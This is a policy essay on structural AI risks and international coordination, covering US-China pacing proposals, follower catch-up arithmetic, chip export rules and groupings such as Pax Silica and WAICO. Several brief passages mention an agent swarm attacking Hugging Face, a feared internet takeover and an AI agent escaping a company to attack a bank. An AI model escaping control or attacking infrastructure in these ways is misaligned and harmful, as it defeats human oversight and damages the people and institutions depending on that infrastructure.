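Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that many of these risks require collective action. Depending on who creates the pressure, two governments might need to act, or twenty, or the companies of one country under a single law. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the category has vague boundaries if it includes every risk with important structural causes. Five examples show how much the necessary parties differ.

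| Structural risk | How the harm arises | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between leaders | Each neglects safety for fear that the other will get ahead | The United States and China, and each government towards its own companies |
| Entry by third states | A follower continues while the leaders hold back | The follower, or the states that supply its chips |
| Concentration of power | A few companies and governments control systems that everyone needs | The leading states at home, and a wider group if others are to have a say |
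| Disruption of labour and public revenue | Employers replace workers, and taxes on wages fall | Each state, with some cooperation on tax |
| Shared dependence on a few models | One fault or one government's order affects many countries at once | Each state for its own fallbacks, and the supplier states for any promise of notice |

### Slowing the race between the leaders

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They reasoned that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The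 Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma that two rival governments face.

Two months later the chief executive of Anthropic proposed an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company and an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments.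 He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their systems safer.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a proposal for four levels of cooperation with China. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and the highest is a full pause.

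In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed making the speed limit American law. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

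The effect of such waits depends on how many generations of models remain before the dangerous ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six, which he calls optimistic, and finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days total about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

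Comparing these totals with the American lead also indicates when an American slowdown would need a Chinese one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States could lose 84 days and stay ahead, but if it lost 12 to 18 months while China kept its pace, it would fall level or behind. Congress could therefore impose a short wait without a foreign agreement, and this would restrain the race among American companies, which are usually only a few months apart. A delay long enough to satisfy Amodei would probably require China to wait too.

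If both governments slowed their companies, each would lose its main excuse for skipping tests. Neither seemed willing in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right that winning means a permanent lead, restraint fails even between patient governments, for the reason shown in the two-player game. Beijing compared Amodei's slowdown plan to a Cold War script. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

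Amodei asked the United States to slow down and protect its lead at the same time. The New Indian Express considers this an unresolved tension and explains why using a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not change what it wants. On that reasoning, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour could do more than another export control. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) offers some support, since Singer thinks China's position may well change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

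China would also need a reason to accept the terms. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal, and to give up the throttling in return for pacing. One such bargain would ease some export controls in exchange for verified limits, but Amodei rules it out because he wants to keep the controls during any talks. The threat of throttling might bring China into talks, but it would also confirm the Chinese suspicion that pacing is a form of containment.

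Critics in the United States have the opposite worry, that any slowdown would help China, as in Leavy's (2026) title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. That is a fair objection to a long unilateral American pause, but a much weaker one to a short wait or a mutual limit that both sides can check. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would become military domination. Military power also depends on factories, energy and alliances, and mutual restraint becomes easier if a lead in models is worth less.

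The hardest part of a speed limit on AI development is checking that both states comply. Amodei's precedent is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but each government would have to trust the other's evaluators or send its own into the other country's laboratories.

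### If a third state keeps going

Suppose the two governments solved all this and paused. A developer elsewhere could still catch up. Let *L* be its lag in months, measured at the leaders' former pace, and let *v* be its own pace as a fraction of that pace. Each month it makes up *v* months of the gap, so it draws level after

*L* / *v* months.

If a follower starts 8 months behind, it needs 8 months to catch up at the leaders' former pace (*v* = 1) and 20 months at *v* = 0.4. Eight months is a plausible starting point because French and South Korean developers have come close to leading models from seven or eight months earlier, though with small models and on a few tests.

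Chip controls reduce *v* because part of AI progress comes from using more computation. As an illustration, suppose that before the pause every developer's training computation grew fourfold a year and better algorithms made each operation three times as productive. Effective computation then grew twelvefold a year. If chip controls stop the follower from using any more computation, only the threefold gain remains. Growth multiplies, so the ratio of the two paces is a ratio of logarithms:

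*v* = ln 3 / ln 12 = 0.44.

The follower now needs 18 months. If the leaders stop publishing work that it can copy, and its algorithms therefore improve only twofold a year, *v* falls to 0.28 and the follower needs 29 months.

The second effect would take time to appear. Papers and weights the leaders have already published would stay available, so the follower might close the first half of an eight-month gap quickly and struggle with the rest. At *v* = 0.8 for the first four months of the gap and 0.25 for the last four, it would take 5 months and then 16, or 21 in all. Paused companies would presumably keep selling access to their best models, and a follower could train on the answers. A pause in training would therefore last longer if the leaders also guarded against distillation. Amodei supports guarding against it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace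 AI development*.

In practice the two leaders would probably resume before the follower caught up. If they resumed when it was three months behind, an initial lag of eight months would allow a pause of 5 months at *v* = 1 and 12.5 months at *v* = 0.4.

The leaders would have more time if they slowed down instead of stopping. If they continue at a fraction *u* of their former pace, the gap closes by *v* − *u* each month and the follower catches up after *L* / (*v* − *u*) months. If *u* is at least as large as *v*, the follower never catches up.

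| Leaders' pace | Months until the follower draws level, *v* = 1 | Months until the follower draws level, *v* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 8 | 20 |
| A quarter of the former pace | 11 | 53 |
| Half the former pace | 16 | Never |

This is a good argument for pacing over pausing when outsiders are not bound by the agreement. But under pacing the leaders themselves keep moving towards the dangerous capabilities, and at half speed they reach in two years what they would otherwise have reached in one.

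The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A follower elsewhere would therefore have little hardware of its own, and the two governments could forbid their data centres to rent it more. They would find it harder to control what hardware it buys, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply much of what advanced chips require. A pause between the two states would therefore last longest if several other states helped to enforce it.

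One proposal would rely on those suppliers almost entirely. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group suggest halting production of chips that can train frontier models while still making chips that can only run approved ones. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that needed 300,000 chips at the start would need about five after ten years. Efficiency gains would probably slow without large training runs to learn from, but they would have to slow a great deal for inspectors to notice the last few offenders.

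### The missile treaty that China never joined

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that a third state can build what two others have given up. China never belonged to the treaty and had only a modest missile force when the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987. By 2017 China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that year that about 95% of those missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

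The United States gave a different reason for leaving, which was that Russia had violated the treaty. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding in December 2018. The United States cited the Russian violation when it gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

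US officials were clearly thinking about China as well. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he complained that the United States was observing limits while Russia and China built such weapons. Within days of the treaty's end, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place intermediate-range missiles in Asia. The United States had also stayed in the treaty for years despite suspecting a Russian violation, and it could have responded with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed.

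The Russian violation was still probably the more important cause. It gave Washington a legal ground for withdrawing that its European allies accepted, and a treaty that only one side obeys does little for that side. If Russia had complied, withdrawing would have meant abandoning a working agreement because of China, which had broken no promise. Chinese missiles made the treaty less useful to Washington and so gave it less reason to save it. Nobody can say with confidence whether Washington would have tried harder to keep the treaty if China had built none.

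Cheating by one party and gains by an outside state can reinforce each other. A government that already suspects its partner of cheating has less reason to be patient if a third state is catching up with both.

In October 2007, the United States and Russia issued a joint statement at the United Nations inviting other countries to give up the missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. China did not accept. It would have had to scrap most of its missile force, while the Americans kept equivalent weapons at sea and in the air. China would have had much less to give up in 1987, when the treaty was signed. The treaty lasted 31 years because a rival missile force takes a long time to build. A pause in AI might give the two leading states only 8 to 20 months before a follower caught up, so they would have to approach likely followers before the pause or very soon after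 it began.

### Would two states be ruling for everyone?

Outsiders have most reason to resent the measures that would lengthen a two-state pause. The New Indian Express observes that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China also slows any other country, including India, which it ranks third. It adds that requiring certificates for models above a certain capability would freeze the ranking of developers on the day the rule took effect. Freedom Bunker reports a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video tools company, who thinks rules for frontier companies would let the incumbents write the terms and keep newcomers out.

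China has made this charge against the United States. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. If China joined the United States in a pause and then helped deny chips to everyone else, India could accuse both countries of the same thing.

A two-state slowdown would do little to reduce the existing concentration of power. The leading companies would keep their customers and data centres, and would face less pressure from rivals. If companies negotiate the limits among themselves, which Amodei would allow through an exemption from antitrust law, they might also find it easier to coordinate on prices or keep out newcomers. A statute that sets the same waiting period for every company gives them less to negotiate. The United States can choose the statute without China's agreement, just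 as each government can break up a monopoly or require it to serve competitors on fair terms.

Neither government's domestic law gives other countries a say in the rules. Brazilian and Kenyan officials have no vote in Congress and no seat at the US-China dialogue, yet the pace that the two powers choose would determine when new medical tools arrive in Brazil and how much time Kenya has to secure its banks. The Korea Times notes that many middle powers want to influence such standards but lack the computing power to build frontier models. If they were invited to sign a finished text, they could accept or reject it but would have no part in drafting it.

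Defenders of a small deal can make a strong argument that a wide one may arrive too late to matter. Governments took nine years to negotiate the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it entered into force twelve years after that. Amodei's 6 to 12 months may be too alarming, but even a danger three years away would come long before a treaty on that timetable.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 among themselves, then opened it to all states. They agreed on the text in Moscow in less than two weeks, after five years of talks in various forums had failed to produce a treaty. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. About a hundred states signed within months. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Still, the three governments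 had ended most of the fallout, which also helped people in countries that had taken no part in the talks.

The three governments began by restricting themselves. An American and Chinese promise to slow their own companies would be similar. Others would have to wait longer for better models, but the promise would not forbid them to build anything. The charge that two states are ruling for everyone becomes much stronger once they withhold chips from countries outside the agreement. They could justify such controls for a short period if a catastrophe seemed close and no wider agreement was ready. That justification weakens with every extension, especially if their own companies are profiting from the lack of competition.

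### Jobs and public revenue

Employers could keep replacing workers with existing models even if frontier development slowed. Many people might still welcome a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) addresses readers who want slower development for ordinary reasons such as job losses, and cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. A slowdown would give governments more time to prepare, but the preparations are mostly domestic. A state can pay for retraining, extend unemployment benefits, or shift taxes from wages to profits and consumption without another state's consent.

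Tax is the main exception, because the money saved on wages can leave the country. Suppose a call centre in the Philippines pays $10 million a year in wages, and the government collects 20% of that, or $2 million. The company then replaces its workers with an American AI service that costs $2 million a year. If it keeps the other $8 million as profit and pays 25% tax on it, the government still collects $2 million. If competition forces the company to pass the whole saving on to foreign customers, the government collects nothing and must also support the unemployed workers.

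A government could tax an imported AI service, but the supplier's home government may object. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Smaller countries are even less able to resist such pressure, so they need an agreement on who may tax the profits of AI companies. That agreement would have to include the United States, so one with China alone would not help the Philippines.

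### Dependence on a few models

The US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which export controls took out of service for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). A foreign customer could have lost the service without doing anything wrong. Switching to a second American supplier might not have helped, because OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

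Dependence can also do harm without any government order. If hospitals in thirty countries use the same model to check prescriptions, one flawed update can cause the same error in all of them on the same day. Each hospital may have sensibly bought the best product, but their choices together create a shared weakness, which is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

The US-China incident channel could carry a warning about such a flaw, but neither government has promised to pass the warning on to other affected countries. Those countries could ask the United States for notice before it suspends a model abroad. The United States could agree to this without China, whose signature would matter only if a Chinese model were involved. An exception for emergencies would be hard to avoid, and a government that fears a model is dangerous will tend to invoke it.

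States can do more for themselves. A health ministry can require hospitals to keep a second supplier from another country and to practise working for a day without AI. It can also store an open-weight model on domestic computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for many routine tasks. But the open weights that protect a hospital from an American export order also let criminals remove the model's safeguards. If Washington and Beijing banned their companies from publishing weights, they would slow some misuse but make every other country more dependent on them.

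## How much do today's wider arrangements cover?

No agreement yet binds both the United States and China to rules about the AI models their companies build. But most other governments belong to some wider arrangement on AI. The United States sets conditions on its chip exports country by country, and several larger groups of states have signed declarations, founded an organisation or agreed to test models together. These arrangements overlap a good deal but contain few rules about dangerous models.

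### Can many bilateral deals add up?

If 20 states wanted to cover one another through bilateral agreements alone, every pair would need its own agreement. That takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements for *n* states, which is 190 for 20 states and 18,528 for the 193 members of the United Nations. If one state instead acts as a hub and signs an agreement with each of the others, 19 agreements connect all 20.

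But the other 171 pairs still have no agreement. Suppose the United States promises to exchange incident warnings with Japan and, separately, with Kenya. If an AI agent escapes from a Japanese company and attacks a Kenyan bank, Japan has no duty to warn Kenya. Kenya will get a warning only if the United States is free to pass on what Japan reported. All 19 deals also end if the hub withdraws.

The United States has run such a network in nuclear energy since the 1950s. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires a foreign government to sign an agreement before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel to it. The partner accepts international inspections and promises not to use the material for weapons. It also needs American consent to enrich the uranium, reprocess used fuel (which can yield plutonium for bombs) or transfer anything to another country. If the partner tests a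 nuclear device, the United States can demand its exports back. About two dozen of these legally binding "123 agreements" are in force.

The terms depend on the partner. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, but won the right to ask for new terms if a neighbour got better ones. Japan has advance consent to reprocess American fuel, and South Korea sought the same consent for years without success. India obtained an agreement in 2008 despite having nuclear weapons and never joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

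Such uneven deals work partly because wider arrangements support them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material, so the United States does not have to rely on its partners' own accounts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group discourages other exporters from selling the same equipment on easier terms. Nobody has set up an equivalent of either for AI chips.

### From worldwide tiers to separate bargains

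Advanced chips give Washington similar leverage, and US policy on using it has changed. The Biden administration tried a single worldwide system with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. But companies in 18 allied countries and territories could get the chips without applying, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), while many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among the countries in this middle tier. A company there that passed a security certification could obtain more than six times its country's entire allowance.

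Most of these requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The administration objected that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It formally withdrew the rule, including its licence requirement for model weights, only in November 2026.

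The administration also made separate deals. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Six months later the Commerce Department allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Middle-tier governments now had to negotiate to find out how many chips they could get, whereas the Diffusion Rule, despite its many faults, had set caps they could look up.

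### The November 2026 chip rule

The Commerce Department's new rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers the people who use the chips as well as the countries that import them. Chinese companies had been getting around earlier controls by renting chips abroad. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated in a January 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of that new capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

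A supplier now needs an American licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and the other countries under American arms embargoes.

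Suppose a data centre in Norway plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. Its supplier needs a licence, even if the chips are split between two linked sites. If the operator takes on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive, the operator has to get permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If the operator will not provide enough information about who owns its customers, American officials will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

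The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to the Emirates also need licences unless they involve only preapproved organisations. About 40 other countries were already on the list, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

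The limit of 750 chips is low enough to obstruct frontier training, but not to prevent a company from rebuilding an older capability. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier cost example, 750 of them perform about 2.6 × 10²² a day. That is enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, while a model like GPT-5 would take about seven years. A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running many copies of a finished one.

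### What a hub can and cannot do

The United States can enforce these conditions by refusing the next shipment, while signatories of a declaration have no such power over one another. The Commerce Department has also said that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond by imposing import restrictions or putting companies on its trade blacklist. Partners take such pressure seriously. A week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors would need records like these to check any future limit on training.

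But a partner can't be sure its terms will last, or that they are as good as its neighbour's. On 15 November, Singapore, Israel and the Emirates joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The next day, the Commerce Department published licence requirements for chips going to Singapore and the Emirates, and made Israeli chip designers ineligible for the "authorized" status that would let foreign factories ship the designers' most advanced products without a licence. The Emirates' treatment had improved only four months earlier, according to the headline "U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict", listed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

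The US government reviews applications case by case, and its partners have no common body where they can compare terms or object together. Like any company, they can send comments to the Commerce Department until 19 January 2027.

A country that dislikes the American terms can also turn to China. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American export rules, but it can do much less about Chinese open-weight models. A ministry can run Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, on computers it already owns without needing anything from Washington. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. These figures overstate the number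 of users, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

The chip rule also does not cover most misuse. It is based on who owns the company renting the chips, whereas the danger depends on what the model can do and who is instructing it. A criminal group in an allied country can rent 50 chips and run an open-weight model on them without anyone applying for a licence. The conditions do not require the United States to test its own companies' models either. In principle, Washington could make testing and incident reporting a condition of buying chips, as it made inspections a condition of buying reactors, but it would then face questions about its own voluntary system.

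### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The declaration of 15 November came from Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI requires. Seven countries founded it in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026).

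Pax Silica includes nearly all the countries needed to control the supply of advanced chips. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as members, but Taiwan, the largest manufacturer, was only a guest at the launch, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers in India described the group as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

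Nothing obliges the members to do so. The founding declaration is not binding (infoLibre, *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, 2026), and ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) described the group in June as based on declarations of principle.

The San Francisco Declaration is similar. In the full text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the United States and nine partners declare a "common understanding" that they should protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience. The word "misuse" appears once, in the definition of the technologies that need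 protecting. No signatory promises to test a model or limit what its companies may build. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The lack of safety rules is deliberate. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, told its June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to ANI's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement that 35 countries signed there as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Some of the group's practical work might still help with safety. The United States is spending $50 million on Pax Pass, a system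 that verifies cargoes of AI goods shipped through Panama. It is meant to speed up trade, but governments that wanted to limit computing power would also need to know where the chips went.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose a treaty, and representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. A month later, ChinaTechNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the number at 38. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight of the newcomers: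 Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

Most states must ratify a treaty after signing it, so a signature alone is not usually binding. China's legislature ratified the world AI cooperation agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

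A binding treaty can still require little of its members. The agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) says that AI should develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions limits dangerous capabilities, and support for open source could spread models whose safeguards users can remove. WAICO may do more about unequal access to AI, a structural problem, than about misuse.

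China says any country may join Waico. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to do so before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The document that deals most directly with dangerous models comes from governments that host few of the leading developers. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint call to control frontier AI. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and they ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses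 a capability threshold.

Press reports conflict on whether France signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official list names 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. France, the United States, China and Britain are not on it. The list is dated 21 September and remained open, so France could have joined later.

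The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times (2026) notes. Its membership is a bigger problem, since nearly all the best models come from countries that did not sign. The United Arab Emirates signed, but France, South Korea and Switzerland, which also have developers of large models, did not.

The Commission's signature matters because the European Union already has a law on general-purpose AI. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law applies to Mistral whether or not France signs a statement, and to American and Chinese companies if they want European customers. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model outside the EU. Helberg has called European rules such as the AI Act "innovation killers", according to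 InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026), so the Act is unlikely to become the basis of an American agreement soon.

### Three older arrangements

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce risks to them. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. China has not signed it, and the United States, which signed under Biden, would be bound by its terms only if it ratified.

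The convention's exemptions leave out much of what matters for frontier AI. It does not apply to national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on unreleased systems. A court could use it against a government that let an algorithm discriminate against some benefit claimants, but it would be little help if an AI agent escaped during a company's internal tests.

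The international network of AI safety institutes is more technical. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched it in November 2024. Members have run the same tests on the same models, in several languages, to find out why their results differ. If they can agree on a method, Kenya's government may be able to rely on a test done in the United Kingdom. But the network has no legal power over companies, and China is not a member.

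Both powers belong to the United Nations, whose General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research each year without prescribing policy. The dialogue brings all member states together and was first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither covers military uses. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

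| Arrangement | United States | China | Binding? | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Yes | No | No | Theft and illicit transfer of technology; no rules on models | Supply disruption and economic coercion |
| WAICO | No | Yes | Treaty; China was the first to ratify, in November 2026 | A general aim of safety | Unequal access to AI |
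| Finnish-Norwegian call | No | No | No | Testing and shared incident reports | Capability thresholds and unequal access, as aims |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 | No | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Partly, through human-rights duties | Partly, through protection of democracy |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes | No | No | Common testing methods | Little |
| UN panel and dialogue | A UN member, but voted against the panel's appointment | Yes | No | Research and discussion | Research and discussion |

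### Pressure to choose a camp

In the summer of 2026 the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its AI opportunity statement. The letter warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", ChinaTechNews reported. The draft was undated and named neither China nor WAICO. Officials had not sent it by mid-August, so it is evidence of what some in Washington wanted, not of settled policy. But it is consistent with Helberg's public position. He has presented Pax Silica as an American alternative to efforts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, which he thinks encourages countries to invest in wasteful duplicates, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

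China objects to the American group in similar terms. The day after the San Francisco signing, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be no "exclusive groupings" in AI, as Tseng reported for The Epoch Times. The declaration does not name China, but its references to "hostile actors" are almost certainly about China. WAICO is open to all countries, but its headquarters are in Shanghai and it began as a Chinese proposal, so American officials are unlikely to see it as neutral.

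Many middle powers have joined more than one group. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica, is a founding member of WAICO and signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for a new international institution. At least eight of the 20 countries behind the call are also in Pax Silica, including Germany, Singapore and Norway. InfoCom reported that EU governments, worried at the time about depending on American technology, refused in March to let the Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica. But the EU joined in June, and three months later the Commission's president signed the call.

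Other governments want to create their own arrangements. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has proposed coalitions of like-minded countries to develop and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain did not join the Finnish-Norwegian call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 gives him an opportunity to pursue this.

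A country can easily belong to several groups while none of them demands much. But if Pax Silica required members to keep certain chips or models away from WAICO states, Kazakhstan could not meet its obligations to one group without breaking with the other. If the letter did force 35 countries to choose, the two camps would also lose shared members that could carry a common incident form or testing method between them.

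### The gaps that remain

None of the groupings stops a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The EU's law imposes duties on developers that release the most capable models in the EU, but it does not cover copies downloaded elsewhere. No group limits the pace of frontier development or has inspectors who could check such a limit. Third states have gained no promise of notice before the United States suspends a model they rely on, even though the San Francisco signatories spoke of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies".

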